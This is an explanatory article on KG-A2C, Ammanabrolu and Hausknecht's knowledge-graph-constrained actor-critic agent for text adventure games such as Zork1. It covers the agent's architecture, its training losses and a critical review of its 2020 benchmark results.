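# KG-A2C: Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht's graph-constrained agent for text adventure games

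## Text adventure games and the problem of choosing a command

KG-A2C is a program that learns to play text adventure games by trial and error, using a method called advantage actor-critic (A2C). Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Matthew Hausknecht, of Microsoft Research, introduced it in *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces* (2020). As it plays, it builds a knowledge graph, a set of short facts such as "kitchen, down, cellar", each made of a subject, a relation and an object. The program uses the graph to keep a record of the game world and to limit which words it may put into a command. This limit matters because a player faces an empty prompt, and almost everything one could type has no effect.

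### What the player sees

A text adventure, also called interactive fiction, prints a description of a place and waits for a typed command. The standard example is Zork I, which research papers usually write as Zork1. *Playing With AI* (2026), a test of chatbots on the game, dates its origin at MIT to 1977 and its commercial release by Infocom to 1980.

The game opens in a field beside a white house with a boarded front door and a small mailbox. If the player types "open mailbox", the game prints "Opening the small mailbox reveals a leaflet." If the player then types "take leaflet", it prints "Taken." Neither command earns points. The player earns points later for climbing into the house through a back window, finding the trap door under the living-room rug and going down it, and collecting treasure. The maximum score is 350. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues,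 2019) uses a walkthrough that finishes the game in 400 commands.

Reinforcement learning suits this setting because the score supplies a reward. A reinforcement learning program, or agent, takes an action at each step $t$, receives a reward $r_t$, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the expected sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Many agents do this by estimating a Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, which is the long-run reward expected after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each move, the agent shifts its estimate towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new situation $s'$.

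The agent never observes the full state of the game. The program keeps a complete record of every object and its condition, but the player sees only a few sentences about the current room. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018), which introduced software for generating simple text games, gives the example of a locked blue chest. The right command depends on whether the player has already seen or collected a blue key, and the room's description may not include that information. The game's reply may not help either, since "Taken" could follow "take blue key" or "take red apple". Researchers call such a problem partially observable, and in practice an agent needs some form of memory to handle it. Rewards are also sparse, and Côté and colleagues estimate that even perfect play in most text games brings one positive reward every 10 to 20 steps.

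### How many commands there are

Commands in these games are usually short. Hausknecht, Loynd and colleagues (2019), in *NAIL*, extracted 20,263 commands from walkthroughs of 188 games. Over 90% were one or two words long, and the longest, such as "attack troll with brass lantern", had five.

Five words is enough to cause trouble. The parser of Zork1, the part of the game that interprets what the player types, recognises 697 words. If any of them can stand in any position, the number of five-word commands is

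$$697^5 \approx 1.64 \times 10^{14}.$$

An agent that tried a thousand commands every second would need about five thousand years to try every possible command once in a single situation in the game.

Most of those strings are not English, let alone sensible English, and a game's own parser offers a way to leave the worst of them out. It works with a fixed stock of command patterns, or templates, such as "put _ in _", with at most two blanks. Zork1 has 237. An agent that picks a template first and then fills its blanks from the vocabulary chooses among at most

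$$237 \times 697^2 \approx 1.15 \times 10^8$$

commands. That is smaller by a factor of more than a million, and the same imaginary agent would now finish in 32 hours. It is still far too many to try at every step of a 400-step game.

Very few of the 115 million template commands do anything at a given moment. A valid action is a command that the game accepts and that changes the state of its world; some later work, such as *A Minimal Approach for Natural Language Action Space in Text-based Games* (2023), uses the term "admissible action". The number of valid actions at each step is uncertain. Hausknecht and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there may be only a hundred, but the conference version of the same paper, *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2020), gives the figure as ten. The transcript of Zork1 in the 2019 appendix fits the lower number better, since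 its lists of valid actions run from four entries at the start of the game to nineteen in a dark cellar. With either figure, fewer than one in a million template commands is valid at a given step.

### Jericho

The templates come from Jericho, the open-source environment that the 2019 paper introduced for training agents on games people wrote for other people to play. It supports 56 games with a points system, from Infocom titles to later amateur work. Jericho decompiles the game file to get the templates, each of which corresponds to a subroutine, and also extracts the vocabulary. A handwritten word list might leave out something essential. Microsoft Research's *By making text-based games more accessible to RL agents* (2020) gives the example of "lantern" in Zork1, a word players need to get far underground.

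Jericho can also find the valid actions, by brute force. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Save the game.
2. List the objects the player could interact with, either by picking noun phrases out of the text or by reading the game's internal object tree, which records what is inside or next to what.
3. Put every combination of those objects into every template and execute the resulting command.
4. If the object tree has changed, add the command to the list.
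5. Restore the saved game and try the next one.

With ten objects at hand in Zork1, the method could require up to 23,700 trial commands for one turn. It misses actions that change only a global variable outside the object tree, though Hausknecht and colleagues describe such actions as rare.

Human players can't do any of this, so Hausknecht and colleagues call such help a handicap, in the golfing sense of an allowance for the weaker player, and ask researchers to report which handicaps their agents use. The 2019 list has five: a fixed random seed, so that the same commands always have the same results; saving and loading; the templates and vocabulary; the object tree; and the detection of valid actions. The 2020 version regroups them into four and counts the location description, inventory and score as a handicap when the agent receives them as extra input.

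The last item on the 2019 list makes by far the biggest difference to the problem, because it lets an agent choose a command from a given set instead of composing one.

Researchers still use Jericho. *TextQuests* (2025) uses its interface to test language models on 25 Infocom games, and *PriorZero* (2026) trains agents on four Jericho games, with the action space size for Zork1 set to 55.

### Agents before KG-A2C

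The Jericho study compared three agents, which differ mainly in how much of the command problem they have to solve.

The deep reinforcement relevance network (DRRN) chooses from a list of actions it is given. He, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space*, designed it for games that print a list of options. One of their two test games offered at most four options at a time, and the other at most nine. One neural network turns the description of the situation into a vector, another does the same for each option, and the agent combines the two vectors into a Q-value for that option. Hausknecht and colleagues rebuilt DRRN for Jericho and gave it the list of valid actions. At the start of Zork1, their trained agent gave "open mailbox" a Q-value of 15.78, against 13.64 for "west", 12.94 for "north" and 12.68 for "south". The agent picks an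 action at random, with higher-valued actions more likely to be picked.

TDQN, or Template-DQN, has to assemble its commands from parts. It extends LSTM-DQN, which Narasimhan, Kulkarni and Barzilay introduced in *Language Understanding for Text-based Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015). LSTM-DQN scored verbs and objects separately and combined the best of each. The largest game in that paper had 222 commands. TDQN applies separate scoring to templates, with three sets of scores, one for the template and one for each blank.

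An agent choosing at random from a hundred million combinations would almost never find a command that works, so Hausknecht and colleagues added a loss term to TDQN's training that raises the scores of templates and words in Jericho's list of valid actions. TDQN therefore needs the list during training but can play without it.

TDQN's weakness is that it scores the parts of a command independently. It can choose "take" as the best template and "north" as the best word, producing the nonsensical command "take north". In one transcript of the fairy-tale game *Gold*, TDQN's commands include "sit on top of cow" and "undo wristwatc with overripe" (the game shortens long words). Hausknecht and colleagues also observed that TDQN tended to overestimate Q-values, because each update takes a maximum over so many possible actions.

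NAIL uses no handicaps and does not train on the game it plays. It consists largely of hand-written modules, which compete for control by scoring how urgently they should act. On reaching a new location, one module types "take all". Another tries "examine" on every noun phrase in the description and keeps the objects that the game recognises. A third pairs those objects with verbs, using a language model built from web page titles to rank "open the door" above "light the door", and a fourth moves to another location when the others have nothing left to try. NAIL stores what it finds in its own knowledge graph and uses hand-written rules to update the graph after common actions. It won a 2018 competition on twenty unseen games. Hausknecht and colleagues report in the NAIL paper that it averaged 2.56% of the available points there, compared with 1.66% for a random agent.

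The Jericho study ran all three, plus a random agent, on 32 games. It divided each score by the game's maximum and averaged the results.

| Agent | How it gets a command | Use of valid actions | Average completion | Zork1 score (of 350) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Draws from a short list of common commands | None | 1.8% | 0 |
| NAIL | Hand-written rules and a language model | None | 4.9% | 10.3 |
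| TDQN | Scores templates and words separately | In training | 6.1% | 9.9 |
| DRRN | Scores each valid action | Always | 10.7% | 32.6 |

These averages are easy to misread. About half of the random agent's 1.8% comes from one easy game, *Detective*, where wandering earns nearly a third of the points, and another game starts the player with 36 points out of 350. The agents also played under very different conditions. DRRN trained on each game separately for 1.6 million steps and TDQN for 1 million, while NAIL got a single attempt of a thousand steps, though its designers had developed it on many of the same games. Hausknecht and colleagues preferred to treat the scores as benchmarks for three separate kinds of agent.

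DRRN and TDQN make the most informative comparison, since they read the same inputs and have the same handicaps. The gap between DRRN's 10.7% and TDQN's 6.1% gives a rough idea of how much performance drops when an agent composes commands instead of picking them. But TDQN did better on *Omniquest*, where many valid actions share a template, scoring 16.8 to DRRN's 5.

### A graph for memory, but a fixed list of actions

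None of this does much to help an agent remember where it has been. DRRN and TDQN take in the latest response, the room description, the inventory and the previous command, but keep no explicit record of rooms they have left. Ammanabrolu had already worked on this problem with Mark Riedl, also at Georgia Tech. Their 2018 paper, *Playing Text-Adventure Games with Graph-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented KG-DQN, an agent that builds a knowledge graph as it explores. It extracts facts from each description with an off-the-shelf language tool and a few extra rules, such as one that records which room is east of another. A neural network then converts the graph into a vector, which becomes part of the agent's representation of the game state.

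KG-DQN also used the graph to shorten its list of actions. Each action got one point for every object it mentioned that was already in the graph, and another if a path in the graph connected its two objects. The agent kept only the highest-scoring actions. It sometimes drew a random action from the full list instead, because a quest might require an object the agent had not yet come across.

Ammanabrolu and Riedl tested KG-DQN on small "home" games generated with TextWorld. On games with ten rooms, it reached the maximum reward about 40% faster than LSTM-DQN. Once trained, it was no better at finishing the quest, averaging 73.7 steps to LSTM-DQN's 72.4. KG-DQN learned at about the same speed with or without the shortened list of commands, so Ammanabrolu and Riedl credited its faster learning relative to LSTM-DQN to the graph's role as memory. The shortened list did help the trained agent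 finish in fewer steps, since without it the agent took 131.7.

The earlier graph-based work used a list of actions fixed before play began, with 143 actions in the smaller games and 562 in the larger ones. Zork1's templates allow 115 million actions. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht, who between them had worked on KG-DQN, TDQN, NAIL and Jericho, argued that using a fixed list did not fully address the problem of composing a command. They proposed an agent that keeps the graph as memory, builds its commands from Jericho's templates, and uses the graph to limit which words can fill the blanks.

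## How KG-A2C builds its graph and composes a command

Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht published a transcript of KG-A2C playing through Zork1's living room. The agent enters from the kitchen with 15 points and an empty inventory. The game describes a doorway to the east, a nailed-up wooden door with gothic lettering to the west, a large rug, and a trophy case with a brass lantern on it and an elvish sword hanging above it. The agent types "take brass". The game replies "Taken." and moves the lantern to the inventory.

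To turn the description into those two words, the agent updates its knowledge graph, compresses all the information it has into one vector, and then picks a template and a word to fill it.

### Reading the room into a graph

Many of the graph's facts come from Stanford's Open Information Extraction (OpenIE), an off-the-shelf program that turns sentences into subject-relation-object triples. In Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht's diagram of the living-room graph, the wooden door "appears to be" nailed shut and the sword "hangs on" the trophy case. OpenIE copes badly with the half-structured text that these games print, so the agent also follows some rules of its own after every action:

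1. A part-of-speech tagger labels the words in the current text. The agent keeps nouns and adjectives as candidate objects.
2. The agent tries the command "examine" on each candidate and discards the ones the game can't examine. The survivors are its "interactive objects".
3. It links objects in the inventory to a node called "you", and all other interactive objects to the node for the current room.
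4. If the agent has just changed rooms, it records how the two rooms lie relative to each other. Going west from the kitchen gives the triple (kitchen, west, living room).

The third rule is slightly different in the paper's main text, where every interactive object is linked to both "you" and the room. The version above comes from the paper's appendix and matches the account in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stacked Hierarchical Attention for Text-based Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), whose agent is built on KG-A2C.

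In the living room, the transcript lists seventeen interactive objects, but many are different words for the same thing. Zork1's parser accepts an adjective in place of its noun, which is why "take brass" picks up the lantern. "Wooden", "strange", "gothic" and "west" all refer to the nailed-up door. Later in the transcript the agent tries "open wooden", "open west" and "open strang", and each time the game responds that the door cannot be opened. (The game's vocabulary cuts words off at six letters, hence "strang".) The word "all" is on every list in the Zork1 transcript, even in rooms whose descriptions don't contain it, so the program presumably adds it by default. "Doorway" and "center" are in the living room's description but not on its list.

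The agent keeps its graph when it leaves a room, so by the time it reaches the living room, the graph should still include the mailbox from the front of the house and the bottle from the kitchen. The graph's quality depends heavily on the extraction rules. *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue* (Ammanabrolu, Tien and colleagues, 2020) describes a later agent, Q*BERT, that replaced these rules with a question-answering model.

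### Turning text, graph and score into one vector

A neural network can't use a paragraph or a graph directly, so the agent converts each into a list of numbers. The agent takes the same four pieces of text as DRRN and TDQN: the room description, the game's response to the last command, the inventory and the last command. On arrival in the living room, the inventory text is "You are emptyhanded" and the last command is "west".

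Each text goes through its own gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that reads a sequence one piece at a time and keeps a running summary. The pieces are whole words or parts of words, from a vocabulary of 8,000 that a separate model learned from transcripts of people playing text adventures. Each GRU starts a turn with its final summary from the previous turn, which gives the agent a little memory beyond the graph. A further layer combines the four summaries into a vector $\mathbf{o}_t$.

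The graph needs a different kind of network, because its nodes have no natural order. Every node $i$ starts with a vector $\mathbf{h}_i$, the average of the vectors for the word pieces in its name and in the relations that point to it. A graph attention network then mixes information between connected nodes, using learned weights to decide how much each neighbour contributes. For node $i$ and its neighbour $j$, the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is

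$$e_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}\big(\mathbf{p} \cdot W(\mathbf{h}_i \oplus \mathbf{h}_j)\big), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}.$$

Here $\oplus$ joins two vectors end to end, training sets $W$ and $\mathbf{p}$, and LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The second formula makes the weights over a node's neighbours add up to 1. For example, the node for the trophy case could give more weight to the sword hanging over it than to the room it stands in. The agent runs several of these attention mechanisms in parallel, joins their outputs and passes them through a final layer to get one vector for the whole graph, $\mathbf{g}_t$.

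The last ingredient is the score, written in binary as $\mathbf{c}_t$. A score of 15 is 1111. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht included it to tell the agent how far it has got during long stretches without reward. The full state vector is

$$\mathbf{s}_t = \mathbf{g}_t \oplus \mathbf{o}_t \oplus \mathbf{c}_t.$$

### Choosing a template, then a word

Jericho's templates group synonyms such as "carry", "hold" and "take". Before training, Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht reduced each group to the wording that human players used most in 425 recorded play sessions. This makes the agent's commands easier to read.

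One GRU, the template decoder, turns $\mathbf{s}_t$ into a probability for each of Zork1's 237 templates. In the living room, "take _" gets 45%, "west" 24% and "turn on _" 11%. The agent then draws one template at random according to these probabilities, in this case "take _". *Thespian* (2023), which presents a role-playing agent built on KG-A2C, describes this sampling step.

A second GRU, the object decoder, picks a word for the blank. It receives the state and the chosen template, and if the template has a second blank it runs again with the first word as an additional input. For a template $\tau$ with $n$ blanks filled by words $o_1, \dots, o_n$, the probability of the whole command $a$ is therefore

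$$P(a \mid \mathbf{s}_t) = \pi_{\mathbb{T}}(\tau \mid \mathbf{s}_t)\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_{\mathbb{O}_i}(o_i \mid \mathbf{s}_t, \tau, o_1, \dots, o_{i-1}),$$

where $\pi_{\mathbb{T}}$ is the template decoder's distribution and $\pi_{\mathbb{O}_i}$ is the object decoder's distribution for blank $i$.

This is the main difference from TDQN, which scores the parts separately. KG-A2C can learn that "north" is a bad choice after "take" and a better one elsewhere. But training doesn't guarantee that it will, and its commands in the transcript include "throw path at forest" and "put out passag".

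The transcript's percentages for objects are harder to interpret than those for templates. In the living room, "window" has 68.5% and "small" has 31.5%. These add up to 100%, so they can hardly be the probabilities from which the agent drew "brass", the word it used. "Window" also has 70% on the first turn, before the game has mentioned a window.

### The graph mask

The object decoder could in principle choose any of the 697 words in Zork1's vocabulary. The graph mask cuts this down to words that the agent has in its graph. If $G_t$ is the graph at step $t$ and $V$ is the game's vocabulary, the mask is

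$$m_t = \{o : o \in G_t \wedge o \in V\}.$$

The decoder may only pick words in $m_t$. If the graph covered only the living room, the decoder could pick "sword", "case" and "lantern", but not "troll", "grue" or "machine". The reasoning is that a player usually can't do anything with an object they have never seen and aren't carrying.

Some games require the player to name something they haven't come across. A mask that allowed only objects in the knowledge graph would make those puzzles impossible to solve, so the agent randomly adds other vocabulary words to the mask with probability $p_m$.

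How much does the mask save? If only the living room's seventeen interactive objects could fill the blanks, the number of possible commands would be at most

$$237 \times 17^2 \approx 68{,}000,$$

compared with 115 million for the full vocabulary. At a thousand commands a second, trying them all would take 68 seconds instead of 32 hours.

But seventeen is too low, because the mask also includes words from earlier rooms. By the time the agent in the transcript enters the living room, it has been up a tree, to the edge of a canyon and through the kitchen. The interactive objects listed along the way add up to about fifty different vocabulary words, and OpenIE may have contributed more.

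| Words allowed in each blank | Number of words | Maximum number of commands |
|---|---|---|
| Zork1's whole vocabulary | 697 | 115 million |
| Interactive objects listed up to and including the living room | about 50 | 590,000 |
| Interactive objects in the living room | 17 | 68,000 |

So the realistic saving at this point in the game is a factor of about 200, not 1,700, and it shrinks as the agent explores. *A Minimal Approach for Natural Language Action Space in Text-based Games* describes the mask as covering only the agent's "immediate neighbours" in the graph, which would put it nearer the lower figure. The definition above doesn't include that restriction, and Xu and colleagues state that KG-A2C's mask uses the full graph.

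The random additions could make the mask larger still. *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) lists a "mask dropout" of 0.1 for a later agent from the same line of work. If this is the same setting as $p_m$ and applies to each word separately, it would add about 65 words to the fifty and raise the maximum to around 3 million commands. That is still far below 115 million, but most of the words in the mask would then be random.

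### Training the actor and the critic

The agent learns from 32 copies of the game running in parallel. Xu and colleagues, who kept nearly all of KG-A2C's settings, updated their network once every eight steps. In A2C terms, the two decoders are the actor. The critic, another part of the network, estimates the long-run reward the agent can expect from its current situation, $V(s_t)$.

After each action, the agent calculates the advantage, which is how much better things turned out than the critic had predicted:

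$$A(s_t, a_t) = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Taking the lantern earns no points, so $r_t = 0$. The advantage of "take brass" therefore depends only on whether the critic predicts more future reward with the lantern than without it.

Training then adjusts the actor's parameters $\theta$ along the gradient

$$-\nabla_\theta\Big(\log \pi_{\mathbb{T}}(\tau \mid \mathbf{s}_t) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_{\mathbb{O}_i}(o_i \mid \mathbf{s}_t, \tau, o_1, \dots, o_{i-1})\Big)A(s_t, a_t).$$

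If the advantage is positive, the agent becomes more likely to choose "take _" in this situation and to fill the blank with "brass", and if it is negative, both choices become less likely. The critic learns at the same time by reducing the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\big(r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big)^2$.

The discount $\gamma$ determines how far ahead the critic looks, but the evidence for its value conflicts. Peng and colleagues give it as 0.9 and say they took the value from the original paper. But Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht published a transcript of another game, *Pentari*, that shows the critic's estimates. On the four turns leading up to a 10-point reward, they are 1.15, 2.39, 5.26 and 10.02. With a discount of 0.9, each estimate should be only about 11% higher than the one before. Instead, they roughly double each turn, which suggests a discount of about 0.5, at least in that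 run. Uncertainty about what to do next can't explain the difference, since the agent gave its chosen template a probability above 90% on the last three of those turns.

The discount matters a good deal in a game like Zork1. A reward ten steps away keeps about a third of its value with a discount of 0.9, but about a thousandth with a discount of 0.5. An agent using 0.5 would have almost no incentive to pick up a lantern that pays off much later.

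### Learning which commands work

Rewards alone give the agent little to learn from when most of its commands do nothing. The training loss therefore includes three more terms, each of which uses Jericho's list of valid actions or the graph.

The template loss rewards the decoder for favouring templates that appear in the list of valid actions. Each template $\tau_i$ gets a label $y_i$, which is 1 if at least one valid action uses it and 0 otherwise. The standard cross-entropy loss over $N$ templates is

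$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathbb{T}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \log \pi_{\mathbb{T}}(\tau_i \mid \mathbf{s}_t) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-\pi_{\mathbb{T}}(\tau_i \mid \mathbf{s}_t)\big)\Big].$$

The formula in the paper has $(1 - \log \pi)$ instead of the standard $\log(1 - \pi)$ and omits the leading minus sign. *A Minimal Approach for Natural Language Action Space in Text-based Games* repeats both differences. Minimising the formula as printed would steer the agent away from valid templates, so it is almost certainly a misprint.

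The object loss has the same form, summed over the blanks, but its labels come from the graph mask. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht define a "valid object" as any object in the mask, whether or not it appears in a valid action. In the living room, "antiquity" and "mailbox" get a label of 1 just as "lantern" does, even though the mailbox is outside the house. TDQN's equivalent loss is stricter because Hausknecht and colleagues took its target words from the valid actions.

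As defined, the object loss mostly trains the decoder to choose objects that are in the graph, which the mask already forces it to do. It can't train the agent to recognize that it can take the lantern off the trophy case but can't move the case.

Some of that information does come from the entropy term, which is there to stop the agent from settling on one course of action too soon:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathbb{E}} = \sum_{a \in \text{Valid}(s_t)} P(a \mid \mathbf{s}_t)\log P(a \mid \mathbf{s}_t).$$

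An ordinary entropy term would cover every action the agent could take, but this one covers only valid actions, so it has a second effect. $P \log P$ falls as $P$ rises from 0 to about 0.37, so minimising the sum tends to raise the probability of any valid action below that level. For example, the term can directly raise the probability of the valid command "take brass", but not that of the invalid "take antiquity". *Knowledge-enhanced Agents for Interactive Text Games* (2023) is consistent with this, as it groups the entropy term with the template and object losses as encouragement to produce valid actions.

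The entropy term's push is probably weak. According to Peng and colleagues, it has a weight of 0.03 in the total loss, compared with 3 for the template loss and 9 each for the object loss and the critic's error. The agent mostly has to learn from the game's rewards which objects matter.

### The help the agent needs

Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht declare the same two handicaps that TDQN uses. One is Jericho's detection of valid actions. KG-A2C needs this for the template loss and the entropy term, but its decoders don't use the list of valid actions to compose a command, so a trained agent can act without it.

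KG-A2C also needs to be able to save and load the game, during play as well as in training. Before each decision, it issues "look" and "inventory" to get the room description and the list of what it is carrying, then restores the saved game so that neither command uses up a move. A human player can type the same commands, but each one takes a turn, which is a disadvantage in places like Zork1's cellar, where a thief with a stiletto attacks the agent in the transcript.

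The agent also relies on Jericho for its templates and vocabulary, which Hausknecht and colleagues listed as a handicap in 2019. The "examine" test is a less obvious form of help. It takes a separate command for each candidate word, so at least sixteen in the living room even if "all" is exempt. A human player who checked every noun and adjective this way would use many turns. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht mention saving and loading only for "look" and "inventory".

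## What the 2020 experiments showed

Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht trained a separate KG-A2C agent on each of 28 Jericho games and scored each agent on the game it had trained on. Each score is an average over five training runs. They tuned the agent's settings on Zork1 and kept them fixed for the other 27 games, so the Zork1 score should benefit most from the tuning.

An episode ended when the agent won, died or had taken 100 valid actions. Commands that had no effect didn't count towards the 100, because an agent that often entered them would otherwise barely get past the opening. KG-A2C enters many such commands. In the Zork1 transcript, it pushes the rug aside, uncovering the trap door, and then enters thirteen more commands before it tries "open trap". Only one of the thirteen, "open case", changes anything.

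Even so, a hundred valid actions are too few to finish a long game. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2020) report in *Interactive Fiction Game Playing as Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension with Reinforcement Learning* that the first 100 steps of a Zork1 walkthrough earn 102 points. That is a fairer benchmark for these agents than the maximum score of 350.

### KG-A2C against TDQN

Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht chose TDQN as their main comparison because it builds commands from the same templates and has the same handicaps. But TDQN trained on one copy of each game while KG-A2C trained on 32, and Guo and colleagues put KG-A2C's total experience at 1.6 million steps and TDQN's at 1 million.

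The main result is that KG-A2C "matches or outperforms" TDQN on 23 of the 28 games, with 16 wins, 7 ties and 5 losses. The ties provide little information because both agents finished all seven of those games with the score they started with. That score was zero in five of the games, 36 in *Advent* and 1 in *Deephome*.

Excluding ties, KG-A2C leads 16 to 5. If the two agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3% of the time, so KG-A2C is very probably the better agent under these conditions.

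KG-A2C's margin over TDQN varies a lot between games. It scored 34 on *Zork1* to TDQN's 9.9, and 50.7 out of 70 on *Pentari* to TDQN's 17.4. But four of its wins are by less than 1% of the game's maximum score, and on *Dragon* it scored 0 to TDQN's −5.3. On three of the games it won (*Spellbreaker*, *Spirit* and *Zork3*), both agents did worse than the random agent in the Jericho study. On *Spellbreaker*, the random agent scored 25 and KG-A2C scored 21.3.

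KG-A2C's worst loss was on *Omniquest*, where it scored 3 and TDQN scored 16.8. Many of that game's valid actions share templates, which should help both agents, so the result remains puzzling.

Averages give a better sense of the size of the improvement. KG-A2C's average normalized score over the 28 games is 10.8%, and TDQN's is 6.9%. These figures use the maximum scores from the Jericho study because the results table in the KG-A2C paper has the wrong maximum for three games: 300 instead of 90 for *Inhumane*, 350 instead of 20 for *Zenon*, and 90 instead of 170 for *Karn*. The *Karn* row seems to contain several numbers copied from the row above it.

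*Pentari*, *Detective* and *Library* account for nearly 60% of KG-A2C's average. All three games are short, with walkthroughs of 34 to 52 steps, and give a reward every two to five steps. On ten other games, KG-A2C ended with no more points than it began with.

Some of these scores are also in doubt because they don't match the paper's learning curves. The vertical axis of the *Pentari* curve stops at 30, but the table gives KG-A2C a score of 50.7. The axis for *Library* stops at 7, but the table gives 14.3. For *Snacktime* it runs from 5 to 11, but the table gives 0. The curves and the table probably come from different runs. If the true *Pentari* score were 30, KG-A2C's overall average would fall by about one percentage point.

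### Stuck at the troll

KG-A2C averaged 34 points on Zork1, and the game's early rewards help explain why many different agents score close to that. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht published a map of these rewards: 5 points for the jewelled egg in the tree, 10 for getting into the kitchen, 25 for reaching the cellar, and 4 for a painting in an underground gallery. The kitchen and cellar together are worth 35. The run in the transcript collects all four rewards, for a score of 44.

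To get much further, a player has to deal with a troll. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht describe 34 points as a local optimum, where the agent collects most of the rewards it can get without fighting. They note that other researchers had reported similar scores. In the transcript, KG-A2C tries to open and later push the sword in the living room, but never picks it up.

People make a similar mistake. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht asked ten people who knew interactive fiction, but had never played Zork1, to try it without a walkthrough:

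- Five reached about 40 points and then died fighting the troll, mostly because they had neglected to bring a weapon.
- Three died in hidden traps before that, with 5 to 15 points.
- Two got well past the troll and scored about 70.

The human players' average works out to the high thirties, slightly above KG-A2C's. But the agent had practised on the game for a very long time, and these players were seeing it for the first time. The comparison is more useful for judging how hard the troll is than for showing that the agent plays at a human level.

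### Taking the agent apart

Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht also ran ablations, which test how much a system depends on one part by removing it. They ran most of these only on Zork1.

| Version of the agent | What changed | Zork1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Full KG-A2C | Nothing | About 34 |
| No mask | Any vocabulary word can fill a blank | About 34 |
| No graph attention | The graph limits words but is not part of the state vector | About 34 |
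| No graph | The agent has neither the mask nor the graph vector | About 34 |
| Word by word | The agent writes up to four words without templates | 8 |
| No valid-action training | The agent never has access to the list of valid actions | 0 |

The fourth row is the strongest evidence against the idea behind KG-A2C, because an agent with no knowledge graph reached the same score as the full version. The only difference was that it learned slightly more slowly than the versions with the mask or the graph attention.

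Zork1 may be a poor test of the graph, because the same troll holds back every version and could keep the benefits of a better memory or a shorter list of words from showing up in the final score. The Zork1 result still isn't evidence for the graph, because the version without one also beat TDQN by 24 points. The whole improvement over TDQN on this game must therefore come from something else. The candidates include choosing words to suit the template, the actor-critic training method and the 32 parallel copies of the game, but none of the ablations separates them.

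The last two rows show much larger effects. Without the list of valid actions, the agent scored nothing in the same number of training steps, even though it still had its graph and its mask. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht concluded that the graph could not yet replace this help. However, the test can't show which part of the help the agent needs most, because it switched off both the template loss and the object loss and also spread the entropy term over every possible action instead of only the valid ones.

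The word-by-word version chose from about two thousand times as many possible commands as the template version. To compensate, Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht gave it a 50% chance at each training step of carrying out a randomly chosen valid action instead of its own command. It also trained for much longer than the others. Its score of 8 was still lower than TDQN's, which is good evidence that the templates matter.

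### Does the mask help?

The mask is the only part of the agent that Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht tested on all 28 games. The full agent did better than the unmasked one on 10 games, did worse on 6, and tied on 12. From this they concluded that "the graph mask and knowledge graph are broadly useful components".

The evidence for the mask is weak. If the mask made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 6 would occur about 45% of the time. Several differences are also tiny, such as 50.7 to 50.4 on *Pentari*, and the table doesn't show how much scores varied between runs.

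The full agent's average normalized score was 10.8%, and the unmasked agent's was 9.9%. The mask therefore accounts for 0.9 percentage points of KG-A2C's 3.9-point lead over TDQN. That gain depends on *Detective* and *Library*. The full agent scored 207.9 on *Detective* and 14.3 on *Library*, while the unmasked agent scored 141 and 9.6. Over the other 26 games, the unmasked agent was ahead by an average of about 0.4 percentage points.

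The unmasked agent's largest lead was on *Deephome*, where it scored 29.2 and the full agent scored 1. It also did better on *Sorcerer* (16.8 to 5.8) and *Spellbreaker* (30.1 to 21.3), but worse on *Enchanter* (7.6 to 12.1), the first game in the same trilogy. *Sorcerer* and *Spellbreaker* require the player to cast spells with invented names, so the mask may have hidden words the agent needed, though the *Enchanter* result is evidence against this explanation.

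The unmasked agent also has two reported scores on Zork1, about 34 in the text and learning curves but 27 in the table covering all 28 games. Using 34 instead of 27 would turn one of the mask's ten wins into a tie and reduce its average benefit to about 0.8 points.

The comparison may understate the mask's value. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht removed the mask only from the step where the agent picks a word. They probably kept the object loss, which trains the agent to prefer words in the graph, so the "unmasked" agent would have learned some of the same restriction.

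Their conclusion about the knowledge graph as a whole is harder to defend. Both versions in the 28-game test built a graph and fed it into the state vector, so the test can't show whether the graph was useful as a memory. Only the Zork1 ablations test that, and there the agent did just as well without it.

### The missing comparison with DRRN

Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht's page on the Microsoft website describes KG-A2C as "outperforming all current agents on a wide set of text-based games", and the paper's abstract makes nearly the same claim. But their results leave out DRRN, which had the highest average in the Jericho study. They had DRRN's scores because both had co-written that study. The TDQN scores in their table match those in the Jericho study's table for every game except *Karn*, and DRRN's scores are in the next column of that study's table.

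Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht justified the choice of TDQN partly on the grounds that it has the same handicaps as KG-A2C. But Hausknecht and colleagues had written that TDQN and DRRN also share the same handicaps.

Guo and colleagues later printed the scores of all three agents side by side. KG-A2C did better than DRRN on 10 games and worse on 10, and they tied on 8. (Guo and colleagues give DRRN 10 points on *Omniquest* where the Jericho study has 5, but DRRN beats KG-A2C's 3 either way.)

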